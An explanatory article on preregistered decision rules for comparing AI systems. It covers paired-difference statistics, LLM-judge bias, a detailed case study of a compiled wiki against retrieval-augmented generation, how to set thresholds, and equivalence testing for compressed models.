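# Preregistered Decision Rules in AI Evaluation: Thresholds, Three-Way Verdicts and Adjusted Results

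## Comparing AI systems under a rule fixed in advance

A preregistered decision rule sets out which results will lead to which verdict on a hypothesis. Researchers write, date and file the rule before the study produces results. The verdict can be supported, weakly supported, refuted or inconclusive, and a threshold is the number a result must reach for a given verdict. Researchers in medicine and psychology have used preregistered plans for years, but those who compare AI systems have only recently started and are still working out what such a rule should contain.

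In most of these comparisons, researchers put the same questions to two systems, which may be two language models or one model with two ways of looking up documents. A short program can grade the answers when each question has one right answer. Open-ended answers need judgement, and because human graders are slow and expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, which is a large language model instructed to score answers or pick the better of two. For each question, the researchers subtract one system's score from the other's, and then they average the differences.

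### A small example and its statistics

Suppose a judge scores systems A and B out of 10 on ten questions. The numbers are invented.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |
| System B | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 |
| A minus B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

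The lead of 0.8 points is the study's estimate of the true difference. The usual definition of the true difference, given in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), treats the ten questions as a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions. The true difference is the difference over the whole pool.

The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one draw of ten questions to the next. In Miller's formula, it is the square root of the variance of the differences divided by the number of questions, here √(0.84 ÷ 10), or 0.29. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two systems' separate standard errors would give a larger value, 0.48, because some questions are hard for both systems and that shared difficulty would count as noise.

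A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.23 to 1.37. If the evaluation were repeated many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this far from zero if the two systems were actually equal. The lead of 0.8 is 2.75 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. The 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05.

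To compute a bootstrap interval, a computer draws ten differences at random from the ten in the table, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the averages, roughly 0.2 to 1.3 here. A posterior probability is the probability that A is really better, given these data and a starting assumption. Many readers wrongly interpret the p-value this way. With a starting assumption that favours no particular value, the posterior probability here is about 99%.

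Ten questions are too few for the multiplier of 1.96, however. The textbook correction for so small a sample replaces it with 2.26, which widens the interval to between 0.14 and 1.46 and raises the p-value to about 0.02. Researchers disagree about how many questions are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets the minimum at about a hundred. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated pass-or-fail tests with a hundred questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals were also overconfident nearly everywhere below a hundred items.

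Arawjo also warns that adding more questions cannot correct for a biased judge. All the statistics above treat the judge's scores as correct, so if the judge favours longer answers, for example, the interval narrows around the wrong number. The usual defence is to show that the judge agrees well with human graders on a sample. But in Arawjo's simulations of rating-scale data, the risk of a false finding was highest for several common measures when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect".

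### How free choices produce a wanted result

A researcher who wants A to lead by a full point could drop question 5, the only one B won. Perhaps A's answer there broke off in mid-sentence, and it seems reasonable to exclude malformed answers. Without question 5, the lead is exactly 1.0. The researcher could also count wins instead of averaging scores, and A's seven wins and one loss would sound decisive. Neither choice is fraud, and either would pass without comment in a methods section. Both are a problem because the researcher would be making them after seeing how they change the result.

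The choice of metric can do this on real data too. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe an attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. Accuracy was close to 100% when the task was to predict whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, mostly because very few posts do. The model explained about 35% of the variation when the task was to predict the number of re-posts. A researcher who had tried both tasks could report only the first result, as a success.

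The instructions given to the judge can also affect which model leads. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) took 500 prompts with two models' answers already written and changed only those instructions. In the four setups where the judge reasoned before deciding, one model scored about 53 to 54 out of 100, where 50 means parity. In the four where the judge gave only a verdict, the same model's answers scored between 49.4 and 49.9, so the nominal leader changed. The verdict-only judge called many more ties but seldom reversed a winner. Rerunning the standard setup unchanged altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, though the total moved by only about a point. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts with slightly different wording, meant to be equivalent, produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions.

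In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judge designs on 600 question-and-answer pairs and found that they were right 96.5% of the time on average, but differed in the kind of mistakes they made. The share of a judge's errors that let a wrong answer through fell by 28.9 percentage points under detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between judge models. This hardly matters when the gap between the systems being compared is wide, but the choice of judge may decide the result when the gap is only a point or two.

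These choices also multiply, as Vaccaro (2026) shows in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, which tested whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 defensible versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, a reversed effect, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed the human pattern and report their agreement as a robustness check.

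### What preregistration fixes

Preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of a study's hypotheses, measurements and analysis, made before anyone has seen the results. Researchers fill in a form on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which timestamps it. In Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, they specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the outcome measure, how they will treat refused or malformed answers and, if a model does the scoring, that model's version and prompt. They also disclose their pilot work, because after many drafts they may have chosen a prompt for giving the answer they hoped for.

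In the example, if the researcher had registered the rule "we score truncated answers as they stand", question 5 would have stayed in and the lead would have remained 0.8. The researcher could still have reported the figure without question 5, but would have had to label it as an analysis added afterwards.

In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test a hypothesis they stated beforehand, so the p-value can be taken at face value. In an exploratory analysis, they search the data for patterns. Exploratory findings are suggestions for the next study, because anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some produced by chance alone. Preregistration allows both kinds of analysis but makes it hard to present exploratory findings as confirmatory. It also allows researchers to change their plans, provided they declare and explain the changes in the final paper.

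Nobody reviews the plan in a plain registration, and a journal can still reject the finished paper for being uninteresting. A registered report puts the plan through peer review before the study begins. If the reviewers approve it, the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the reward for a positive result, and it lets reviewers fix a bad design or a vague decision rule while it is still easy to change.

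### From clinical trials to AI agents

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, largely to help recruit patients. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the idea of judging a study by its plan to Martin Johnson, who introduced it at a new parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s. Registration became routine in medicine after 2005, when leading journals began refusing unregistered trials.

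Psychology turned to preregistration because many of its published findings had failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites the large replication project of 2015, in which 36% of the repeated studies found statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Preregistered psychology studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. That fits the view that loose analysis had inflated earlier results, though researchers who choose to preregister may also differ from the rest in other ways.

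In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed preregistration for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration. They drafted lists of questions for each common type of paper and argued for registered reports.

Søgaard and colleagues replied in 2023 with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The main objection in it is that registration would push the field towards confirmatory work, although much good research on language models starts from curiosity. For example, one team found that what a multilingual model learned in one language carried over best to languages of similar structure, which the team could hardly have registered in advance. The answer in the dialogue is that such work is exploratory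 and need not be registered, and that researchers can reclassify a study as exploratory if it changes course. This answers the objection about the rules, but it deals less fully with incentives, because supervisors will steer students towards projects that can be registered if registration brings prestige. One of the philosophers accepts this and welcomes it. The objection has little force for a study comparing two systems on a stated hypothesis, since such a study is confirmatory from the start.

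Søgaard and colleagues recommend registration only where a false finding could do real harm, as in medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they argue, experiments are quick to repeat and mistakes soon come to light. Vaccaro, in a 2026 paper that makes the case for AI agents as experimental subjects, draws the opposite conclusion from how easy experiments are to repeat. When another run costs pennies, a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. Vaccaro's argument seems stronger, because an exact repeat of a published experiment makes the same flattering choices and so reproduces the result, and few reviewers have time to try the alternatives.

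Neither side claims that registration stops a researcher who is determined to cheat. Test questions are often public, so a researcher can run the whole comparison in private and register it afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent it. Honest researchers also sometimes stray from their plans. Still, registration is becoming part of routine documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI evaluations, includes a check for a publicly verifiable registration that predates the evaluation.

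### Why a hypothesis needs a rule

Suppose the researcher in the example had registered the models, prompts, judge, exclusions, and the hypothesis that A gives better answers than B. The result is 0.8, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.46. Is the hypothesis supported?

If any lead that is statistically distinguishable from zero will do, it is. If users would not notice a gap smaller than one point, it is not. With a threshold of half a point, the estimate passes, but an analyst who wants the whole interval above half a point will say that it fails. And a result that falls short might count as refuted, as weakly supported or as inconclusive. A researcher could defend any of these readings, and the registration is compatible with all of them. (A claim that A and B are equally good would be worse off still, since it needs a test of its own.)

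The early forms mostly left the decision rule open. For an ordinary experiment, van Miltenburg and colleagues ask how the researcher will analyse the results and test the hypotheses. Only in their form for reproduction studies do they also ask what would count as success or failure, and what the margin of error is. Vaccaro's template requires a "decision rule for interpretation", such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect size. Without such a rule, a researcher can see a result of 0.8 before deciding how to interpret it.

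## A complete case: a compiled wiki against document retrieval

Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, registered a decision rule with a threshold of 2.0 points and measured a difference of exactly 2.000, which would have supported the hypothesis. But the registration also required an adjustment if two LLM judges disagreed by more than a set amount, and they did. The adjustment reduced the difference to 1.625 and changed the verdict to weakly supported. The study is small, and Cochran published the scores behind each verdict, so anyone can check the calculations.

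### The two systems

The study compares two ways of helping a language model answer questions about a collection of research papers. The more common way is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Cochran's version first cuts each paper into passages of about 512 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The program then writes several variants of each question, searches by meaning and by keyword, ranks the results, keeps the best five passages and runs a check on them. The model writes its answer from those passages. It cannot retrieve more once it has started writing, which is why Cochran calls the system "single-round".

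The newer way is a compiled wiki. R&D World's *Is Karpathy's viral LLM wiki helpful?* traces its popularity to April 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder now at Anthropic, outlined the idea on GitHub. Other programmers followed with more than a dozen versions. In Cochran's version, the model reads all the papers in advance and rewrites them as linked pages about concepts, sources and other topics. For each question, the model has up to 30 turns to list the pages, open the ones it selects and submit an answer.

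The idea implies three trade-offs. A wiki should be better at combining information from several papers, because the model has already written down many of the connections between them. It may lose detail, because the model has paraphrased everything. It should also take a lot of computation to build but little to consult, so that after enough questions it uses less in total than retrieval. Cochran tests each trade-off with a separate hypothesis.

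Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the wiki and answered the questions for both systems, so a difference between answering models cannot explain any result. But the systems still differ in how they store and search the papers and in how much computation they use on each question, so the study cannot show that the compiled pages alone caused a difference in results.

### The questions and the judges

The collection holds 24 papers, eight each from AI ethics and law, climate science, and precision medicine. Cochran wrote 13 questions about them. Four require the model to combine information from several papers. Three ask for a single fact, such as a confidence interval from one clinical trial. The other six are about changes over time, conflicting findings and policy.

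Before any run, Cochran labelled eight of the questions as likely to favour the wiki, three as likely to favour retrieval and two as neutral. An average over all 13 would therefore tilt towards the wiki. The first hypothesis uses only the four questions that combine papers, all expected to favour the wiki, and the second uses only the three single-fact questions, all expected to favour retrieval.

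Two LLM judges scored the answers. GPT-5.4 was the primary judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro the second judge. Neither belongs to the same model family as Claude, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own style of writing. They gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 10 on four criteria:

- **Grounding:** whether the claims trace back to the source material.
- **Organisation:** whether the answer reads as one account or as separate fragments.
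- **Conflict awareness:** whether the answer names findings that contradict each other.
- **Connection:** whether the answer links findings from at least two papers.

The judges saw the answers labelled A and B, assigned at random for each question, which hid the systems' names but not their styles. The wiki system wrote continuous prose, averaging 740 words per answer, while the retrieval system wrote bullet points with citations, averaging 385. The primary judge's notes suggest that style affected the scores, because the judge gave flowing prose higher marks for organisation even when the answer contained errors. Two people checked a separate measure of citations, but no person checked the scores on these four criteria, so the first two verdicts reflect the preferences of two language models.

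### The three rules

For the first hypothesis, Cochran predicted that the wiki would lead by at least 2.0 points on both connection and organisation. On each criterion, the lead is the wiki's mean score over the four questions minus the retrieval system's mean. The paper paraphrases the registered rule as having three outcomes:

- **Supported:** both leads are at least 2.0.
- **Weakly supported:** both leads are positive, but at least one is below 2.0.
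- **Refuted:** either lead is negative.

This rule is conjunctive, so the hypothesis counts as supported only if every listed criterion passes. A large lead on connection cannot make up for a lead on organisation that is too small to pass.

For the second hypothesis, Cochran predicted that the retrieval system would do at least as well as the wiki on grounding for the three single-fact questions. This test is much easier to pass, because a lead of zero is enough.

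The third hypothesis is about token use, and it also has two parts that must both hold. Building the wiki must take more tokens than building the retrieval system, and answering the questions with the wiki must take fewer tokens than answering them with the retrieval system.

The rules for the first two hypotheses are point rules, which compare the estimate with the threshold and ignore the uncertainty around it. Cochran registered them as comparisons of averages, not significance tests, on the grounds that there were very few questions and that errors in LLM judges' scores are not independent.

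### Working out the first verdict

The primary judge scored the wiki's organisation 9 on all four questions and the retrieval system's 7, 8, 8 and 5. The wiki therefore led by 2, 1, 1 and 4 points, a mean of exactly 2. The table shows its lead on each question, with short descriptions in place of Cochran's labels.

| Question | Primary judge: organisation | Primary judge: connection | Second judge: organisation | Second judge: connection | Average: organisation | Average: connection |
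|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy attacks as copyright evidence | +2 | +8 | 0 | +7 | +1.0 | +7.5 |
| Real-world data on side effects | +1 | +2 | 0 | +4 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Audits across fields | +1 | +6 | +2 | +8 | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Gaps in eelgrass monitoring | +4 | +9 | +3 | +9 | +3.5 | +9.0 |
| **Mean** | **+2.000** | **+6.250** | **+1.250** | **+7.000** | **+1.625** | **+6.625** |

The primary reading, the result from the main registered measurement before any adjustment, uses only the primary judge's scores. The lead on connection is 6.25, far above the threshold. The lead on organisation is 2.000, which also passes because the rule requires "at least" 2.0. One point less for any of the wiki's four answers would have lowered that lead to 1.75.

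The adjusted reading, the result after a stated correction, uses the average of the two judges' scores. The second judge saw no difference in organisation on two of the four questions and put the mean lead at 1.25. Averaging the judges question by question gives leads of 1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, with a mean of 1.625. The lead on connection rises slightly, to 6.625, but under a conjunctive rule it cannot make up for a shortfall on organisation.

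| Reading | Lead on connection | Lead on organisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 6.250 | 2.000 | Supported |
| Adjusted | 6.625 | 1.625 | Weakly supported |

Under the registration, if the two judges' scores for any answer differed by more than 2 points on a criterion, the tests of the first two hypotheses would use the average of the judges' scores on that criterion instead of the primary judge's score. The paper would also report the unadjusted figures. The largest disagreement was 4 points on organisation and 6 on connection, so the averages applied to both, and the official verdict is "weakly supported".

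Without that clause, Cochran could have seen the scores and then chosen between two defensible readings that gave different verdicts. An author who wanted a success could have reported the primary judge's result and mentioned the second judge as a rough check. The clause mattered more here than the exact threshold because it removed that choice.

Cochran departed from the registered plan by having the second judge score all 13 questions, and disclosed the change. The plan had the judge score only three, and only one of those was among the four questions that combine papers. The disagreements on the original three were already large enough to require averaging on all four criteria.

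### The second verdict depends on one question

The retrieval system passed its test on single-fact questions, but the two judges disagreed about which system did better. The published totals and disagreements are enough to calculate each judge's scores. The table shows the retrieval system's lead on grounding.

| Question | Primary judge | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval in a clinical trial | +1 | +3 | +2.0 |
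| Equilibration ratios in a climate paper | +3 | −6 | −1.5 |
| Success rate of a privacy attack | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| **Mean** | **+2.000** | **−0.667** | **+0.667** |

The adjusted reading determines the verdict here too, because the judges differed by as much as 6 points on grounding. The lead of 0.667 is above zero, so the verdict is "supported". The second judge's scores alone would have refuted the hypothesis.

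The second judge scored the retrieval system higher on two of the three questions, and on the first its margin was wider than the primary judge's. Its negative mean comes entirely from the climate question, where the primary judge gave the retrieval system 9 and the wiki 6, while the second judge gave them 4 and 10. One of the judges must be badly wrong about whether those answers follow from their sources, and averaging the scores does not show which. A person could probably find out in a few minutes by checking the answers against the paper.

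The judges disagreed on grounding on other questions too. Cochran calculated rank correlations between the two judges' scores across all 26 answers, where 1 means the judges put the answers in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for connection, 0.65 for organisation and 0.04 for grounding. The second judge also gave the wiki close to full marks on every criterion, averaging 9.69 on grounding against the primary judge's 6.31.

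Cochran suggests that the judges agreed most on connection because it has the most concrete definition. Judges can check whether an answer links two papers, but they have to rate grounding from an overall impression. This explanation is plausible, but four criteria are too few to establish it, and Cochran did not vary the definitions to test it. The second verdict is weak evidence that retrieval preserves detail better, because it rests on only three questions and on the criterion where the judges agreed least.

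### The third verdict

The cost hypothesis failed by a wide margin. Its first part held, because building the wiki used about 905 million tokens, 645 times the 1.4 million used to prepare the retrieval system. Most of the wiki's tokens were stored text that the model reread, which providers bill at about a tenth of the normal price. With that discount applied, the ratio was still between 97 and 115.

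The second part of the hypothesis failed. To answer the 13 questions, the wiki used 1,651,357 tokens (about 127,000 per question) and the retrieval system used 78,093 (about 6,000 per question), so the wiki used 21 times as many. The hypothesis is refuted because both parts had to hold.

Cochran had also registered a formula for the break-even point, the number of questions after which the wiki's savings would offset the tokens used to build it. The formula divides by the tokens the wiki saves per question. That saving was −121,020, so the formula gives a negative number of questions. Each question widens the wiki's deficit, and building the wiki with fewer tokens would not change that.

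This is the firmest of the three verdicts because it rests on counted tokens instead of judges' opinions, and no plausible counting error would turn a factor of 21 into a saving. But it applies only to a wiki that a model browses page by page. Cochran cites a 2026 study by Bailing Zhang in which a program retrieved the relevant wiki pages for the model, and the wiki used only a fraction of the text that ordinary retrieval did. The ratio would also be different in money than in tokens, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token.

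### The registered checks

Cochran registered two checks on the first two hypotheses, neither of which could change a verdict. One was a bootstrap interval. The other was the posterior probability that the true lead met its threshold, calculated using a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. Cochran registered the label "strongly corroborated" for any lead where this probability was at least 95%.

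| Lead tested | Threshold | Reading | Mean | Bootstrap 95% interval | Probability of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, organisation | 2.0 | Primary | 2.000 | 1.00 to 3.25 | 44.0% |
| Wiki, organisation | 2.0 | Adjusted | 1.625 | 0.75 to 2.88 | 28.3% |
| Wiki, connection | 2.0 | Primary | 6.250 | 3.50 to 8.50 | 93.8% |
| Wiki, connection | 2.0 | Adjusted | 6.625 | 4.13 to 8.50 | 96.7% |
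| Retrieval, grounding | 0 | Primary | 2.000 | 1.00 to 3.00 | 93.7% |
| Retrieval, grounding | 0 | Adjusted | 0.667 | −1.50 to 2.00 | 66.0% |

Only the adjusted lead on connection earned the label "supported". For organisation, the primary reading met the threshold exactly, but the model gave a 44% chance that the true lead was 2 points or more. An estimate exactly on the threshold would give 50% if the starting assumption favoured no value. The model instead starts from a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls the estimate down from 2.000 to 1.819 and lowers the probability. If the primary reading had decided the verdict, organisation would have been labelled "supported" even though its true lead was slightly more likely than not to be below 2 points.

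The official verdict on the second hypothesis is "supported", but the probability that retrieval is at least as good is 66%. A reader who saw only the verdict would probably assume a much higher probability.

The bootstrap intervals need even more caution than the small samples in the earlier simulations suggest. With three questions, only 27 sequences of draws are possible. The chance of drawing the question with the lowest difference all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The same is true of the question with the highest difference. The interval for grounding therefore runs from the lowest of the three differences to the highest, −1.5 to 2.0, and contains no further information about uncertainty.

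### Leaving out one question at a time

Cochran also recalculated the second result, leaving out each question in turn. This is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats an analysis with one choice changed to see whether the verdict depends on it. The adjusted lead on grounding was 1.75 without the climate question, 0.25 without the question on privacy attacks, and zero without the clinical trial question. Zero still passes because the rule allows a tie. The verdict therefore held in all three cases, but only narrowly in the last two.

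The published scores are enough to repeat this exercise for the first hypothesis. The lead on connection stays far above the threshold whichever question is left out, so only the lead on organisation needs checking.

| Question left out | Organisation, primary reading | Organisation, adjusted reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Privacy attacks as copyright evidence | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Real-world data on side effects | 2.33 | 2.00 |
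| Audits across fields | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Gaps in eelgrass monitoring | 1.33 | 1.00 |

Without the question on side effects, the adjusted lead is exactly 2.00 and the official verdict would have been "supported". Without the eelgrass question, the primary reading would have given "weakly supported" as well. The choice between the two verdicts therefore depends on which four questions Cochran happened to write. The wiki's lead over this retrieval system stays well above zero on both readings in every version.

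### The 77-minute breach

Cochran committed in the registration that neither system would start answering the questions, and the judge would not start scoring, until the registration was accepted. The wiki started answering 77 minutes before it was accepted. Cochran reports the breach in the paper and gives the sequence of events, with times in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time, 6 May 2026 unless stated | Event |
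|---|---|
| 5 May, 01:41 | Cochran fixes the questions and the scoring guide |
| 20:08 | Cochran freezes the design, including rules and thresholds |
| 20:55 | The wiki starts answering |
| 22:12 | The Open Science Framework timestamps the registration |
| 22:16 | The retrieval system starts answering |
| 22:56 | The primary judge starts scoring |

The risk is that Cochran could have read some of the wiki's answers while the plan could still be changed. If the answers were well connected but poorly organised, for example, Cochran could have lowered the threshold for organisation or replaced that criterion. The choice of questions also matters, because most were labelled as favouring the wiki.

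Three facts limit this risk. The questions and scoring guide were fixed 43 hours before the wiki started. The rules and thresholds were saved in the project's files 47 minutes before it started, and the registration refers to that saved version. No judge produced a score until 44 minutes after registration, so nobody could have set the threshold to fit the scores.

The first two facts are weaker than the third because they rely on dates in the project's own version history, which the person saving a file can set. The Open Science Framework's timestamp comes from an outside body. Cochran accepts that the breach weakens the claim to preregistration and that the timestamps limit the room for adjustment without eliminating it, which seems fair. The result isn't particularly suspicious either, since the wiki would have received the better verdict without the registered averaging clause.

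### A stronger opponent for the wiki

The first verdict applies to one retrieval system, which searches once per question. A single search is known to work poorly for questions that draw on several documents. After seeing the main results, Cochran built a variant that first asks the model to break each question into two to five smaller ones. The program searches for each separately and removes duplicate passages, and the model answers the original question from the remaining passages. The answering model, the papers and the answer-writing instructions stayed the same.

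This experiment was not part of the registration, but Cochran wrote down three predictions before running it. The first was that the variant would close at least half of the wiki's lead on connection. The variant closed 94% of that lead on the adjusted reading and 88% on the primary reading.

| Wiki's lead over | Connection, primary | Connection, adjusted | Organisation, primary | Organisation, adjusted |
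|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original retrieval system | 6.25 | 6.63 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Variant with smaller questions | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The second prediction, that the variant would use five to ten times as many tokens per question as the original system, also held. The variant used 6.3 times as many, still less than a third of the wiki's total. It took 26.8 minutes to answer the 13 questions, slightly longer than the wiki's 22.0, because it ran its searches one after another. The third prediction, that the variant's citations would support its claims more often on questions requiring several steps, failed on Cochran's corrected figures.

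If the registered rule for the first hypothesis had applied to this comparison, the verdict would have been "weakly supported" on the primary reading, because both leads are positive but small, and "refuted" on the adjusted reading, because the wiki trails by a quarter of a point on organisation. A gap that small on four questions is no evidence that the wiki is worse. Changing the opponent moved the wiki's lead on connection by about six points, far more than changing the judge did. Registering the opponent in advance would not guarantee that it is a strong one.

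Other researchers have found that compiled wikis do best on questions that span documents. In *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026), a compiled wiki beat retrieval on 59 questions about a very small collection, and its lead was roughly three times larger on questions that combined pages than on lookups. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) compares a wiki with HippoRAG 2, a stronger retrieval system that connects facts in a graph before searching. The wiki led by 5.0 and 8.9 percentage points on two groups of questions that needed several documents, and trailed by 2.3 points on questions that needed one. This makes it less likely that the wiki did well in Cochran's study only because it was compared with a weak retrieval system.

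Answer length could also explain the scores. The original retrieval system averaged 385 words per answer, the variant 604 and the wiki 740, and the scores for connection rise in the same order. A longer answer has more room to link papers, and a judge may prefer it just because it is longer. Cochran did not control for length and proposes repeating the comparison with answers of equal length, or with the same amount of retrieved text.

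## Setting the threshold

In the wiki study, the lead was exactly 2.000, so it would have failed even on the primary reading if Cochran had written "more than 2.0" instead of "at least 2.0". A registration has to settle details like this as well as the number.

### What the threshold has to state

Suppose a researcher registers the prediction that model A will beat model B by 5%. The first ambiguity is whether 5% means percentage points or a relative gain. If B answers 60% of the questions correctly, A needs 65% in the first case but only 63% in the second.

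The researcher also has to specify what to average over, such as questions or benchmarks. Suppose A leads by 2 points on a benchmark of 900 questions and by 10 points on a benchmark of 100. The prediction fails if the lead is averaged over all the questions (2.8 points) but passes if it is averaged over the two benchmarks (6 points).

The direction matters because a prediction of "a difference of 5 points" would also succeed if A lost by 5. The choice between "at least" and "more than" matters most when the result can take only a few values. The average of four whole-number leads moves in steps of 0.25, so it can easily equal a round threshold.

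Finally, the rule should state the minimum data for any verdict. Without a minimum, a researcher who dislikes a result can decide afterwards that the sample was too small. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, choose between two first moves in small mazes described in text, then looked for traces of the rejected path in the model's internal activity. A maze was usable only if the model had chosen the better move, so Sion could not know in advance how many would be left. Under the registered rule, the result would count as "insufficient" with fewer than 180 usable pairs of mazes or fewer than 100 families, each a set of variants of one maze. 293 pairs from 200 families qualified.

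### Three sources for the number

| Source | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A is better than B | With enough data, a trivial lead passes |
| Smallest effect of interest | A is better by enough to matter | Somebody has to judge what matters |
| Equivalence margin | A and B are close enough to interchange | A wide margin makes the claim easy |

Zero is the easiest threshold to defend because nobody has to choose it, but a large evaluation can statistically distinguish a lead from zero even when no user would notice it. With 10,000 questions that varied as much as the ten in the first example, the standard error would be about 0.009, small enough to detect a lead of 0.02 on a ten-point scale.

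When the measure is a success rate, the baseline is the rate that guessing would achieve instead of zero, and this rate is easy to get wrong. In a follow-up experiment, Sion used pairs of mazes with opposite correct answers and counted a pair as a success if both answers were right. Guessing seemed to give a 25% success rate, but a predictor that always gives opposite answers to the two mazes gets both right or both wrong, so it succeeds half the time even if it is guessing. When Sion simulated such a predictor, the rule reported a discovery every time. Sion found the mistake before collecting the data and switched to accuracy on single mazes, where guessing gives 50% however the two answers are related.

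The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, fixed in advance. It should be based on the decision that the result will inform. A one-point lead may be enough if A is free and easy to adopt, but may not justify switching if that means rewriting a company's software. A common mistake is to set the threshold at the lead the researcher expects. Even if that expectation is exactly right, the estimate will fall below the threshold about half the time, and the claim will not be supported.

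An equivalence margin is the largest difference at which two systems still count as equivalent. It can equal the smallest effect of interest, but to claim equivalence the researcher has to show that the true difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* applies such a margin to medical prediction models, where two patient groups count as equally treated if their relative risk lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Since 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80, the result doesn't depend on which group comes first in the ratio.

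Drug developers often tie the margin to natural variation. *An evaluation roadmap for critical quality attributes from tier 1*, which deals with near-copies of biological medicines, calls choosing the margin the critical and challenging step and sets it as a multiple of the original product's variability. This gives the margin a basis outside the researcher's preferences. But it also makes a more variable original easier to match, which would be a flaw in a test of AI systems that are supposed to be reliable.

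### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

When developers compress a language model to run on cheaper hardware, usually by storing its numbers with less precision, they commonly claim that the compressed version is equivalent to the original, or about as good. They often base this claim on the two versions having similar scores.

Suppose the compressed model is really 5 points worse, and only one of the two models is right on about 18% of questions. With 100 questions, an ordinary significance test would miss the loss about 78% of the time. If a nonsignificant result counted as equivalence, the developer would be most likely to establish equivalence by running a very small test.

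In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how often real evaluations are too small to settle the question. Singh tested 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, taken from public records, for both a difference and equivalence within 2 percentage points. The tests detected a difference in 390 comparisons and established equivalence in 121. In 1,207, or 71%, they established neither. These counts imply that 11 comparisons passed both tests, meaning that the models differed, but by less than 2 points. The records come from one community leaderboard and one vendor, so the percentages may not hold for compressed models in general.

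### The two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test assumes that the systems differ by at least the margin unless the data show otherwise. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits the procedure to Schuirmann and Westlake. Suppose a compressed model scores 0.5 points below its original, with a standard error of 1.0 point.

1. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin, here 2 points.
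2. The researcher tests the assumption that the compressed model is at least 2 points worse. The observed difference, −0.5, is 1.5 points above −2, or 1.5 standard errors. Rejecting the assumption at the 5% level takes more than 1.645, so it stands.
3. The researcher tests the assumption that the compressed model is at least 2 points better. The observed difference is 2.5 standard errors below +2, which is enough to reject it.
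4. The researcher concludes that the models are equivalent only after rejecting both assumptions. Here one survives, so equivalence is not established.

In symbols, with d for the observed difference, m for the margin and SE for the standard error, both of these must hold:

(d + m) ÷ SE > 1.645 and (d − m) ÷ SE < −1.645

With four times as many questions, the standard error would halve to 0.5. The same observed difference would then be 3 standard errors from one margin and 5 from the other, so the models would count as equivalent within 2 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference with either number of questions, so it could not show that only the larger sample supports equivalence.

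A quicker way to run the procedure is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −2.1 to 1.1 with the smaller sample and from −1.3 to 0.3 with the larger. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error. These chances do not add up, because a model cannot be both 2 points worse and 2 points better than another, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%.

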